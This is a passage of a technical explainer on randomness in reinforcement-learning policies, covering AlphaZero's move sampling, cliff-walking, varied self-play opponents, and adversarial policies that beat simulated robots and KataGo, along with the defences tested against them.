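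Optimal deterministic strategies also exist for Go and chess. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely from self-play, and its successor AlphaZero both sampled moves in training and played greedily in matches.

Neither program plays directly from its network. The network takes a position and puts out a probability $P(a)$ for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations, 1,600 of them per move in AlphaGo Zero's self-play. At each point in a simulated continuation, it follows the move with the highest value of

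$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result found so far after the move, $N(a)$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the count grows, so moves with good results end up with most of the visits.

The program then chooses its actual move from the visit counts:

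$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

This is the softmax function applied to the logarithms of the visit counts. Suppose three moves have 800, 600 and 200 visits. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125, in proportion to the counts. At temperature 0.5, they are 0.62, 0.35 and 0.04. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of playing the move with 800 visits approaches 1.

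AlphaGo Zero used a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of each self-play game, so that training would cover many different positions, and then lowered it to near zero. Stopping sampling partway through makes sense because the final result of a game is the training target for the value of every position in it, so a random blunder late in a game would label a winning position as lost.

Sampling from visit counts can't help with a move that the search never visits. AlphaGo Zero therefore also added noise at the *root*, the current position from which the search starts:

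$$P'(a) = 0.75\,P(a) + 0.25\,\eta(a)$$

The noise $\eta$ is a random set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which usually concentrates most of the noise on a few moves. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.1% and the noise gives it 40%, the search starts with about 10% for that move. This is high enough for the search to examine the move in depth, but the search can still drop it if the results are bad, so the noise widens the search without forcing the program to play poor moves.

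*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a program called AlphaZero. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per training move and sampled its moves in proportion to their visit counts. The researchers adjusted the noise to the typical number of legal moves, with parameters of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. They trained the network to predict the search's probabilities and the results of games, instead of using the policy-gradient formula. Because the search compares alternative moves before the program plays one, AlphaZero depends less than an ordinary policy-gradient learner on playing a move to learn its value.

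In matches, AlphaZero always played the move with the most visits. Over 100 games each, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. Silver and colleagues did not repeat these matches with sampled moves, so the scores don't measure what greedy selection contributed. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a more direct comparison. In some games against an opponent with a fixed opening book, AlphaZero randomized its own openings slightly to avoid repeating games, and it lost more games as a result. This is consistent with the view that random moves weaken play, but the wiki's description is brief and secondhand.

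A greedy agent's strength depends heavily on which quantity it maximizes. DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, always playing the network's most probable move. That player had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, which played the move its search had visited most, had a rating of 5,185. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) A strong match record also doesn't imply low exploitability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that reliably beat KataGo, a Go program that learns in AlphaZero's style.

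### Learning a deterministic policy from noisy behaviour

AlphaZero samples and acts greedily at different stages. Some methods go further and learn the value of greedy behaviour while the agent is still behaving randomly. Q-learning does this with actions from a finite list. After taking action $a$ in situation $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, it adjusts its estimate by

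$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Because of the maximum, Q-learning computes the value of the next situation as if the agent would act greedily from then on, even if an epsilon-greedy rule is about to pick a different action. Random moves affect which actions the agent gets data on, but the update targets don't account for them. With a table of values and suitably shrinking step sizes, the estimates converge to $Q^*$ as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every situation.

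With continuous actions, finding the maximum at each step is itself a hard problem. *Deterministic policy gradient* methods avoid it by training one network, $\mu_\theta(s)$, to output a single action and another, the critic, to estimate $Q(s,a)$. They change the first network's parameters in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\right]$$

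This formula uses the slope of the value with respect to the action, whereas the policy-gradient formula above averages over actions. The agent still needs noise in its training actions, because the critic can't learn the slope from a single point. Suppose the true value of an action is $-(a-2)^2$ and the policy currently outputs 1. An agent that only takes action 1 learns that its value is −1, which fits a rising curve as well as a falling one. If noise sometimes changes the action to 0.9 or 1.1, the agent gets values of −1.21 and −0.81, which give a slope of 2 and show that larger actions are better. Once training ends, the designer removes the noise and the agent takes $\mu_\theta(s)$ itself.

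### The cliff-walking example

Removing the noise can change which policy is best, as Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's cliff-walking example shows. An agent has to cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the rest of the bottom row is a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The code in *Numerical Computing with Python* uses a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide. The shortest route on it, along the cliff's edge, takes 13 moves, and a route along the top row takes 17.

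The example compares Q-learning with SARSA, a method whose name lists the data it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. SARSA replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with the value of the action that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Both learners choose actions epsilon-greedily with an epsilon of 0.1, so they move at random 10% of the time. A random move is equally likely to go in any of four directions, which gives an agent walking along the edge a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each move. Over the ten squares beside the cliff, its chance of falling is about 22%. The edge route is four moves shorter than the top row, but it is worse for an agent that keeps making random moves, because the agent loses about 22 points to falls on average.

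SARSA's estimates include those falls, because the actions it learns from include the random ones, so it learns the longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning estimates values as if there will be no further random moves, so it learns the route along the edge and keeps falling off during training. The average score per run settles at roughly −25 for SARSA and −50 for Q-learning. If both agents then stop making random moves, the order reverses, with Q-learning's route scoring −13 and a route along the top row −17. Someone who chose between the two by their training scores would therefore have picked the wrong one for greedy deployment.

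Like SARSA, policy-gradient methods improve a return that includes the effects of the agent's random mistakes. The difference is that the policy can become less random as it learns, unless an entropy bonus keeps its randomness high.

If the designer gradually lowers epsilon to zero, SARSA and Q-learning both converge to the route along the edge. Walking beside the cliff loses roughly $10 \times (\epsilon/4) \times 100 = 250\epsilon$ points to expected falls, while moving one row further up loses two points to extra moves. The edge therefore becomes the better route for SARSA once epsilon falls below about 0.008.

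SARSA's detour could also help a greedy agent if something else, such as a slippery floor, sometimes pushed it sideways. But if the floor had been slippery in training too, Q-learning would also have learned to keep away from the edge, given enough slips. Q-learning ignores only the agent's own exploratory moves, and slips are part of the environment's response to each action.

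## The case for varying what the policy trains against

An opponent is part of the learner's environment, and the designer chooses that opponent. Supporters of varied training think this choice matters more for robustness than how the learner selects its own actions. The designer can vary the opposition by having one opponent sample its moves, by using several different opponents, or both.

### A greedy opponent gives one reply per position

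In a turn-based game with no dice and no hidden cards, two players who always choose their top move replay the same game until a training update changes one of them. If the opponent samples instead, and its top move has a probability of 0.9 on each of its 20 turns, it makes the top move every time in $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of games. In the other 88%, it plays a different move at least once.

A learner that keeps seeing one line of play gets good at that line, because training corrects its replies only in the positions that come up. Its moves everywhere else depend on the network's starting weights and on whatever carries over from the positions it has seen. Suppose it wins every game on the line but only 30% of games in which the opponent leaves it. It then beats the greedy opponent every time. If the same opponent samples its moves and so stays on the line in only about 12% of games, the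 learner wins about 0.12 × 100% + 0.88 × 30% ≈ 38% of games. The learner has learned a best response to one line of play, and this weakness doesn't show up in its perfect training score.

Most training is less extreme, because the learner samples even if its opponent doesn't. The learner's varied moves lead to new positions, but the opponent still gives only one reply in each. Suppose each side has two plausible moves per turn. After five turns each, a sampling learner can encounter 32 different sequences against a greedy opponent and 1,024 against one that also samples. The greedy opponent never plays the other plausible move in a given position, so the learner gets no practice responding to it.

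A sampling opponent also makes mistakes, and the learner may learn to rely on them. Suppose a safe move is worth 0 points, while a trap wins 1 point if the opponent falls for it and loses 0.05 if it doesn't. Against an opponent that falls for it 10% of the time, the trap scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.055 points on average, so the learner sets it. An opponent that never makes this mistake then gains 0.05 points each time. The learner is allowing for the opponent's random mistakes, whereas SARSA in the cliff-walking example allowed for its own. If the designer lowers the opponent's temperature during training, the trap becomes worse than the safe move once the error rate falls below about 4.8%.

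### Dice, random moves and varied teachers

Greedy self-play produced one of the early successes of reinforcement learning. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program whose neural network estimates the expected result of a position. In training, the program played both sides and always made the move with the best estimate. One version started with random weights and took only the raw board as input. After 200,000 games, it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which was trained on experts' games. A later version, with hand-designed inputs and a short search, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

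The dice kept these backgammon games varied even under greedy play. The chance that two games have the same dice on three rolls in a row is about 1 in 7,600. Tesauro thought this variety was key to self-play training. He warned that in a game without chance, self-play might cover only a narrow range of positions and produce a terrible strategy that still gives consistent results against itself. He suggested adding noise to such games by randomizing the starting position or sampling the moves.

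But dice also help learning in other ways. They help games between beginners end, so that the network gets a final result to learn from. They also make the chance of winning change smoothly between similar positions, whereas in chess a small change can turn a win into a loss. We therefore can't tell from TD-Gammon's success how much the variety contributed. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, also trained a competitive backgammon network that always played its top-rated move. They used simple hill-climbing, which changes a champion network and keeps the changes that make it play better, so TD-Gammon's success may be due partly to the game as well as to its learning method.

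Go has no built-in randomness, so Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski added some in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*. Their network scored the position after each legal move, and they sampled a move from a softmax over the scores. They feared that greedy self-play would trap the network in a poor but stable way of playing. In theory this shouldn't happen, because White would learn to exploit Black's habits and Black would have to change them, but they still considered it a practical risk. They didn't report a greedy run for comparison.

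Sampling alone didn't make self-play efficient. An early network with a plain design needed 659,000 games on a 9×9 board to play slightly better than Wally, a weak free program. Schraudolph and colleagues then built the symmetries of Go into the network and compared self-play with training against Wally. The networks improved at a similar pace at first, but training against Wally soon gave better results against both Wally and a commercial program, The Many Faces of Go. After about 2,000 games, the network trained against Wally began to overfit, and its results against Many Faces got worse. The researchers switched its opponent to Many Faces, and after another 1,000 games it reliably beat that program set to a low playing level.

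The learner sampled its moves in this experiment, and Wally also played some random moves, which the researchers had added to make it weak enough for a beginner. The learner still overfit to its single opponent despite this randomness. However, Wally played a smaller share of random moves as the network improved, so it became more predictable during training. Schraudolph and colleagues also cite Arthur Samuel, who wrote a checkers program in the 1950s. He advised against learning from games that the program won, because its predictions might then reflect the loser's poor play.

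Training against a perfect opponent can also be too narrow for a different reason. A perfect tic-tac-toe player never loses, so a learner that trains only against one never gets to turn an opponent's blunder into a win, and may then fail to beat a mediocre player who blunders often. In *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, Epstein (1994) argued for a broad variety of training experience with play at many levels, whether the variety comes from the game itself or is deliberately introduced by the designer. Epstein found lesson-and-practice training particularly effective. As Tesauro describes it, the learner alternates short sessions against experts with longer sessions of self-play.

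### Deterministic opponents in Big 2

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compared different opponents to train against in a four-player card game. Each player starts with 13 cards that the others can't see. Players take turns either beating the combination on the table or passing, and the first to get rid of all their cards wins. The winner scores one point for each card left in the other players' hands, and each loser loses one point for each card they still hold.

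The study used two learning methods. One was PPO with an entropy coefficient of 0.05, and the other was Monte Carlo Q, which learns the value of each action from the final result of the game. Each method trained in three ways, for 320,000 games each time:

- In current self-play, the latest policy held all four seats.
- In checkpoint self-play, the learner's opponents came from a mixture of the latest policy and up to 20 earlier versions.
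- In the last version, the learner played against three copies of Smart, a deterministic program with hand-written rules, such as not breaking up pairs and saving twos, the highest cards.

Patwa then tested each agent in 1,000 games against three copies of a test opponent, so an agent as strong as its opponents would win 25%. The test opponents were a random player, a simple player that always played its weakest legal combination, and Smart. The table gives the percentage of games each agent won.

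| Method and training opponents | Random player | Simple player | Smart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, current self-play | 90.1 | 64.8 | 43.5 |
| PPO, checkpoint self-play | 88.7 | 61.6 | 40.6 |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9 | 55.4 | 37.8 |
| Monte Carlo Q, current self-play | 80.5 | 50.2 | 32.5 |
| Monte Carlo Q, checkpoint self-play | 75.4 | 44.1 | 28.8 |
| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9 | 46.7 | 29.9 |

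The agents trained only against Smart did worse than the agents from current self-play, even against Smart itself. With enough data and exploration, this training should have produced a best response to Smart. Patwa hypothesizes that a deterministic opponent keeps steering games into the situations its rules favor, so the learner sees a narrower range of positions and legal plays. The random deal still varies the games, but the opponents always handle a given situation in the same way.

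The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis, because it measured results and not the range of situations. A simpler explanation is that the learner gets training data from all four seats in current self-play but from only one against Smart, so it has far fewer decisions to learn from in the same number of games. Smart also differs from the learner's own policy in strategy and strength, not just in being deterministic. Each figure comes from a single training run. For PPO, the gap of 5.7 percentage points against Smart is about 2.6 times the standard error from playing only 1,000 games, but that leaves out the variation between training runs.

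In self-play against the current policy, an entropy bonus makes the opponents more random along with the learner. Patwa tested this bonus with PPO. Without it, PPO often gave its top action a probability above 90%, even on an opening play where the best choice was unclear. Its win rate against Smart was 37.1% with no bonus, 43.5% with a coefficient of 0.05 and 39.7% with 0.10. Less predictable opponents may have taught the learner more, but the results also fit Patwa's explanation that the bonus improved the learner's exploration and made the finished policy harder to predict.

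To test this directly, researchers could freeze one trained policy and use it as the opponent in two otherwise identical training runs. The opponent would sample its moves in one run and always play its top move in the other. They would then test both learners against new opponents. The experiments in backgammon, Go and Big 2 support sampling the opponent's moves only indirectly, because each also changed another factor or left one unresolved.

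### Why one sampling opponent may not be enough

Even if training against opponents that sample their actions helps, sampling varies play only around one policy. Suppose a game has 20 turns, and two good plans are to attack on the left every turn or on the right every turn. An opponent that picks a side at random each turn will attack on the left all 20 times in about one game in a million. If the designer keeps two opponents, one for each plan, and picks one at random before each game, the learner meets the all-left attack in about half its games. A single policy could produce the same mixture if it remembered its first choice and stuck to it, rather than choosing independently each turn.

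Another limitation is that there is always a deterministic best response to a fixed opponent, whether or not the opponent samples. In the earlier example, a learner that trains only against the player who favored rock does best by always playing paper, which would make it completely predictable.

In self-play this can lead to cycling. If each new version of a rock-paper-scissors policy is a best response to the previous one, a version that plays rock is followed by one that plays paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, so training appears to make steady progress, but every version loses all its games to some opponent.

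*Fictitious play* avoids this by having each player respond to the average of the opponent's past play, not just to the latest version. The table shows one learner whose opponent has the same history. The learner starts with rock, and when two moves are equally good, it switches instead of repeating its last move. The last column gives the exploitability of a player who draws a move at random from the whole history.

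| Moves so far | Rock, paper, scissors | Next best response | Exploitability of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | Paper | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | Scissors | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | Rock | 0.17 |
| 10 | 4, 3, 3 | Paper | 0.10 |
| 100 | 34, 33, 33 | Paper | 0.01 |

The learner still cycles, but the average approaches the equilibrium of one third for each move. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that such averages converge to equilibrium strategies in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

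Her result applies to the average, not to the latest version. In the example, the latest version is always a single move with an exploitability of 1, even after 100 rounds. To benefit from the guarantee, a designer has to either deploy the whole mixture, for example by drawing one saved version before each game, or train another network to imitate the average.

The theorem also assumes exact best responses. Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that a reinforcement learner may never find one. It can get stuck on a strategy that no small change improves, or its network may be unable to represent the best strategy.

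### Training against earlier versions

Many self-play programs use part of this idea by saving old versions of the policy and drawing training opponents from them. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tried this with simulated bodies in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. When each agent trained only against its latest opponent, one could get ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen earlier versions of the opponent was more stable.

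Bansal and colleagues compared four ranges of earlier versions from which to draw training opponents in sumo, using a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". For each body, the resulting policies played one another at many points in training. The table gives the average percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were draws.

| Training opponents drawn from | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
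| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest version only | 25 | 53 | 34 | 41 |
| Last 20% of versions | 40 | 40 | 36 | 42 |
| Last half of versions | 63 | 17 | 36 | 41 |
| All versions | 35 | 54 | 50 | 32 |

Training against only the latest version gave the fewest wins for both bodies, but the best range of past opponents depended on the body. The researchers think this is because an untrained humanoid can't stand up, so games against very early versions end within a few steps and the policy learns little from them. An untrained ant on a small platform is still a useful opponent. All four policies learned by sampling their actions with PPO, so the differences come from the choice of opponents, not from how the policies chose actions. But the policies competed only with one another, so the results measure relative strength, not exploitability.

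In Big 2, adding earlier versions of the policy as opponents made the results slightly worse. For both learning methods, checkpoint self-play won less often than current self-play against all three test opponents. Patwa suggests that old versions make mistakes that the learner has already learned to punish, so games against them use up a small training budget without addressing its current weaknesses. The Big 2 runs took only 7 to 13 hours on a laptop, and Patwa thinks that variety might improve robustness in longer runs.

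This evidence against older opponents is weak. PPO's drop against Smart was 2.9 percentage points, about 1.3 times the standard error from the number of test games. Seats held by earlier versions also produced no training data, so the learner again had fewer decisions to learn from. Still, the humanoid results fit the explanation that an earlier version adds useful variety only if it can still challenge the learner.

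### The air hockey result

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) reports a much larger effect. The organizers of a robotics competition supplied a simulated table with two robot arms and a baseline player. Orsula trained one agent only against this baseline and another by self-play. The self-play agent faced an opponent drawn at random each episode from a pool that initially held only the baseline. Orsula added a frozen copy of the learner to the pool every 1,000 episodes. Once the pool reached its limit of 25 opponents, each new copy replaced a random member.

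| Match | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline-trained agent against the baseline | 14.5 to 0.1 |
| Self-play agent against the baseline | 6.1 to 0.2 |
| Baseline-trained agent against the self-play agent | 0.7 to 14.3 |

The baseline-trained agent scored more than twice as many goals against the baseline as the self-play agent did, but lost heavily to the self-play agent. A designer who looked only at results against the baseline would have chosen the wrong agent for a competition with unknown opponents.

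This is strong evidence of overfitting to one opponent, and randomness elsewhere in training didn't prevent it. Orsula's method learns a model of the game and trains the policy partly on random sequences the model generates. Orsula had hoped these sequences would prepare the agent for unfamiliar opponents, but the result ruled this out. The sequences could only vary the play of the one opponent the model had learned about.

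However, the experiment compares only two agents, and the only new opponent for the baseline-trained agent was the self-play agent. It doesn't measure how either would do against a wide range of opponents. It also doesn't separate the effect of the pool's variety from the effect of self-play opponents getting stronger as the learner does.

The studies also differ on whether training against varied opponents makes an agent worse against a particular one. In air hockey, self-play made the agent score fewer goals against the baseline. In Big 2, the agents from current self-play did better against Smart than the agents trained only against Smart. Perhaps the air hockey agent trained long enough (100 million simulation steps) to learn to exploit one opponent thoroughly, while the Big 2 agents did not.

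Variety in playing style also helped in the competition. Orsula trained agents with balanced, aggressive and defensive rewards. The defensive agent got nothing for scoring a goal and lost points for letting one in. Eight saved versions of each, along with the baseline, then formed the starting pool of opponents for a new agent. Earlier versions from a single training run may all play similarly, so changing the rewards is a way to get opponents with different aims.

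### Populations of opponents

Different random starting weights can also produce variety. Bansal and colleagues found that after long training, a policy could be good against its own opponent but poor against one from another training run. They trained three policies together, drawing each one's opponents from past and present versions of all three, and compared the best of them with the best of three policies from separate self-play runs. The policy trained in the group was clearly better with the humanoid body, but there was little difference with the ant body, perhaps because separate ant runs produce similar behavior.

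The policies from Bansal and colleagues' contests were still exploitable after training against varied opponents. Czempin and Gleave recall that an earlier team trained adversaries that beat these policies, using only 3% as many training steps as the victims had. When the team trained a victim further against one of the adversaries, the victim learned to resist that adversary but remained vulnerable to a new one.

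Czempin and Gleave suspected that the victims had met too few kinds of opponent. They tested this in two small zero-sum games by training a main policy against a population of $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between the main policy and its opponents, and every policy trained for 25 million steps. The researchers then froze the main policy and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps. For each setting, they trained five main policies and attacked each with three adversaries.

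In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating policies from ordinary self-play. They generally needed more steps against policies from larger populations, and almost twice as many with a population of 80. The results were noisy, though. With more training, adversaries eventually beat the population-trained policies on average, while their average results against the self-play policies got worse after about 20 million steps. The self-play policies also differed widely between runs, with some already hard to beat and others easy.

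The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which is the target. Its opponent, the aggressor, tries to get closer to the target than the defender and has to infer which landmark it is from the defender's movements. Czempin and Gleave trained the aggressor against populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 defenders. After 25 million steps, adversaries did much worse against these aggressors than against one trained by self-play, and they needed at least as many training steps as their victims to gain an advantage. Training against two defenders worked about as well as training against sixteen, which the researchers attribute to Simple Push having only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more.

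The attacks on Simple Push worked only after the researchers added a channel that let the players send each other messages. The messages had no effect on the game, but an adversary could use them to confuse its victim. Learning to ignore such messages may take less varied training than learning to handle many styles of play, so the success with two opponents may not carry over to other games.

Population training takes a lot of compute because every opponent has to train too. A population of 80 requires 81 times as many training steps as the main policy alone, yet in Laser Tag it made adversaries take only about twice as long to succeed. The extra training is easier to justify if a defender can limit how many games an attacker can play against the policy. Czempin and Gleave expect the number of opponents needed to depend more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions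 it has, but they tested this in only two games.

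## Do random moves protect against an adversary trained to win?

Researchers have trained adversarial policies against simulated robots and Go programs that chose actions at random to some degree, and many of the adversaries won easily. Each adversary trains only to beat a single fixed victim, so these experiments directly test the idea that a policy should be harder to beat when its opponent can't predict its next action.

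### A frozen victim's randomness works like dice

Suppose a frozen victim samples action $a$ from its policy $\pi$ while the adversary takes action $b$. The adversary then faces an environment in which the next situation $s'$ has the probability

$$T'(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where $T$ describes the rules of the game. The victim's draws are now part of the environment, like dice, and the adversary looks for actions that do well on average over them.

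Sampling protects a player of matching pennies because the reply that beats heads loses to tails. It gives no protection when one reply beats every action the victim is likely to draw. Suppose a Go program has 20 turns in which one particular move would save a group of stones. If its network fails to detect the danger and gives that move a probability of 0.1% each turn, sampling would save the group in 2% of games. At 5% per turn, sampling would save it in 64% of games. A greedy program would never save it.

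### Attacks on simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked the policies that Bansal and colleagues had trained for their simulated contests. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps with PPO and could observe the victim's actions but not its network. The paper describes the victim as sampling every action from its policy.

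In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so unusual behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins.

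To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues replaced its information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. This "masked" runner won 99% of games against the adversary, although it did worse against the ordinary blocker. The adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed. A robot's policy usually samples joint forces near a mean action, so most samples in a given situation are variations on the same reaction. If that reaction makes the robot fall, small random changes to it are unlikely to help.

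The attack worked less well in other contests. In sumo wrestling, an adversary loses at once if it falls over, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It won 88% of games against one humanoid victim but only 62% and 45% against two others, and ordinary trained opponents beat those two more often than it did. The adversary did poorly against four-legged victims. The experiment shows that policies that sample can be easy to beat, but Gleave and colleagues did not repeat the attacks on victims that always took the mean action, so their results don't show whether sampling gave the victims any protection.

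### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not especially skilled, and a stronger policy might have had fewer weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a neural network with tree search, and the adversary does too. Ordinary tree search would predict the victim's moves with the adversary's own network, so Wang and colleagues changed it to sample those moves from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives. The attacker must therefore be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but doesn't need access to its weights.

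The adversary played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to the full program, so it first played older versions without search. As it began to win, it moved on to newer versions and, in the second attack, to versions that searched more.

The first attack, the *pass adversary*, used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. It gets KataGo to pass when passing loses the game. Under the scoring rules in these matches, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are doomed. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and it won the three in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move in each game, its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%.

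Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the pass adversary lost every game. They repeated the attack against this version and produced the *cyclic adversary*, whose training took 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller enemy group and then captures the whole ring.

| Adversary | Search steps per move by KataGo | Games won by the adversary |
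| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | None | 99.9% |
| Cyclic | None | 100% |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | 1 million | 82% |
| Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |

The last two results come from only 50 games each. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo already plays better than any human with 128 search steps per move, while 10 million steps can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but it takes a lot of computation and doesn't fully protect KataGo.

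The adversaries win because KataGo's network misjudges certain positions, not because they play Go well. Amateurs can beat them. In games against the cyclic adversary, the network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. If it rates an endangered ring of stones as safe, that rating gives moves that would save the ring no advantage over moves elsewhere. Sampling among the moves the network favours changes which one KataGo plays but leaves the ring in danger.

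An attacker doesn't need to predict KataGo's individual moves. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the cyclic attack from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Wang and colleagues also tried a program that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can. Playing White, it won 45% of games against KataGo running without search, but its wins usually depended on the bonus points that White gets for moving second. It stopped working well once KataGo used four search steps per move.

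*Approximate exploitability* describes a similar attack on a copy of AlphaZero. In small games where exact exploitability is known, its trained adversaries came reasonably close to that figure. In Go, an adversary quickly learned to win almost every game, however much AlphaZero searched. Wang and colleagues cite lower win rates for this attack, 90% without search and 65% with 800 search steps per move. The adversary exploited the way computer programs score the final board without removing dead stones. Human players would remove them and award the game to AlphaZero. The attack was much less effective against AlphaZero in chess.

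### How random was KataGo?

KataGo samples each move from its search's visit counts, using the same temperature rule that AlphaZero used in training. Wang and colleagues give the formula, but their table of key settings doesn't list the victim's temperature. Indirect evidence comes from a later paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), in which Tseng, McLean and colleagues changed the victim's settings during training to match their evaluation games more closely. The new settings include a temperature of 0.50 early in the game and 0.10 later.

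A temperature of 0.10 raises visit counts to the tenth power before turning them into probabilities. Three moves with 800, 600 and 200 visits would have probabilities of 94.7%, 5.3% and about one in a million. If Wang and colleagues used similar settings, KataGo played almost greedily for most of each game, and we can learn little from its losses about how a program that sampled at temperature 1 would do.

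The games without search may be better evidence. Wang and colleagues describe sampling from the network's probabilities as a perfect model of a victim that doesn't search, which suggests that this victim sampled its moves. It lost nearly every game to both adversaries. But their main experiments varied how much the victim searched and didn't vary its temperature. A direct test would run the same attack on the same network at several temperatures, training a new adversary for each.

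### Knowing the victim's habits still helps

The human expert didn't need precise predictions, but one version of the attack won much more often with them. The pass adversary trained only against KataGo without search. Against KataGo with 8 search steps per move, it won 15% of games when it modelled KataGo as having no search, and 88% when it fully simulated KataGo's search each time its own search reached KataGo's turn. Giving the adversary more search steps did not raise its win rate when it used the no-search model.

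KataGo was equally random in both cases, and neither version of the adversary had access to KataGo's next sampled move in advance. The better model gave the adversary more accurate probabilities for KataGo's moves. A defender might therefore benefit from keeping those probabilities secret, whereas a policy with zero exploitability would need no secrecy. The experiment doesn't show that more even probabilities would have helped KataGo.

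Modelling KataGo accurately also wasn't always sufficient or necessary. When KataGo used 16 search steps per move, the pass adversary won only 8% of games even with the full simulation. Full simulation didn't improve the cyclic adversary's results against victims with up to 128 search steps, because it already did so well with the model that takes less compute. Perhaps the pass attack depends more on prediction because it needs KataGo to make one particular move at the right time, whereas a ring can stay vulnerable for many turns.

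### Training Go programs to resist the attack

If the weakness is in how the network evaluates positions, a more natural defence is to train it on the positions it evaluates wrongly. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary had lost all 50 test games against a new version using 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 search steps per move.

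Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training a victim against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved victim. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength.

The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's main developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for group safety that fails for large rings.

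The table shows how adversaries trained against these victims did. The last column gives each adversary's training compute as a percentage of the victim's.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's search steps | Adversary's wins | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
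| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

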